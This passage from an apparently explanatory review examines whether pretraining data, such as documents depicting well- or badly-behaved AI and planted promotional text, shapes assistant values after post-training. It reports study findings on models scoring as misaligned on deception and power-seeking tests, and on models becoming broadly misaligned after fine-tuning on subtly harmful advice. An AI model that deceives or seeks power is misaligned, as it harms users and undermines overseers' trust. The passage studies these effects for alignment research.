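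Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these directions and adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. The evidence that a model keeps its ability to represent a trait is stronger than the evidence that it keeps a single direction for that trait. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. When the team used dialogue or stories instead of descriptions to find the vector for evil, the vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet all of them worked, so several quite different directions can push a model toward the same trait.

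A model needs to represent rudeness to understand a rude comment or write a rude character, so finding that representation in an assistant doesn't mean the assistant is rude when nobody steers it. The study also did not vary the training text, so it can't show which pages created the vectors or whether removing comments would have changed them.

### Does post-training override pretraining?

There are good reasons to expect post-training to outweigh pretraining. It comes last, and it trains the model on the kind of answers that users will see. In the brand-preference experiments, fine-tuning removed most of what base models had learned from planted texts. Tice's results also partly support this view. The base models in the first table scored from 0.9% to 73.5%, but post-training cut that range by about half. After post-training, the model with bad examples throughout behaved better than the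 ordinary one.

Post-training changed personality scores even more. Tice and colleagues measured them with TRAIT, the multiple-choice test from the junk-tweet study. The base model trained with good examples scored lower than the ordinary base model on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the effect of the training text on these traits. The finished Olmo 3 7B, a stronger model of about the same size, had a misalignment score of 13.6% without any of Tice's documents. So the good examples may partly make up for weaknesses that other improvements in training would also correct.

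Later training can also undo good behaviour. When Tice's team fine-tuned their models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on good examples.

Still, some effects of pretraining survived post-training in these studies. Four-fifths of the benefit from the good examples remained after 2.15 million conversations and the preference training. Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the models' scores changed little. Minder's team varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, and the token-zero models kept their lead on the constitution questions and dilemmas throughout. However, the total number of examples was fixed, so the ordinary model might catch up with longer training on matched answers.

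How much of a pretrained trait survives probably depends on whether post-training covers the same behaviour. Tice's safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was about deception and power-seeking, so little in post-training directly opposed what the model had learned about those subjects. By contrast, polite example answers directly oppose rudeness, the one trait that supervised fine-tuning suppressed in Olmo 3. Something similar may happen with sales talk, since example answers that give advice without plugging a product also teach the model not to plug one.

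Even these experiments may underestimate how much commercial post-training can change. Tice's team left out reinforcement learning, and Minder's used only supervised fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The junk-tweet study doesn't fill this gap. Training on many more example instructions failed to repair its assistant fully, but the junk was added after the original post-training.

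### Why menus and spam may act differently

Tice's documents describe an AI making almost the same choices as those in the test, and Minder's reflections state values in what later becomes the assistant's own voice. A list of headlines does neither, and a spam comment may express the preference of someone selling a phone app but contains nothing to indicate that an assistant should share it. The large effects in these experiments are therefore not evidence that leftover boilerplate changes an assistant's values.

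Some of the less successful variants are closer to ordinary web text. Tice's team tried adding 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories also showed well-behaved AI, but they worked much less well than the targeted documents. The team suggests that too much of each story is plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes decisions. Both explanations would apply even more strongly to a web comment about a closed bridge.

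In their smaller models, Minder and colleagues replaced the reflections with short summaries of the same documents. These models, and models with third-person reflections, scored close to the ordinary model on the constitution questions. So inserting short text into millions of pages did little to change a model's values unless the text was about right and wrong and written in the assistant's voice. However, the summaries did slightly improve resistance to jailbreaks. They were also clean and relevant, unlike most boilerplate.

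The amount of text is a less important difference, at least for advertising. The good examples made up about 1% of Tice's training text, and the reflections made up about 0.5% of Minder's. Promotional lines were 2.2% of all lines in FineWeb, although reader comments might make up only 0.04% of a corpus, by the rough estimate from the comment-survival figures. A corpus like FineWeb probably contains enough sales talk to have an effect if a model connects it with the assistant's role.

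An experiment on that question would have to test models both before and after post-training. Minder's token-zero model looked almost the same as the ordinary one until the final conversations revealed the difference, and a base model trained on thousands of friendly product plugs could also look harmless at first. The choice of conversations would matter too, because marketing copy or shopping advice might reveal a habit that examples about mathematics and code would leave hidden.
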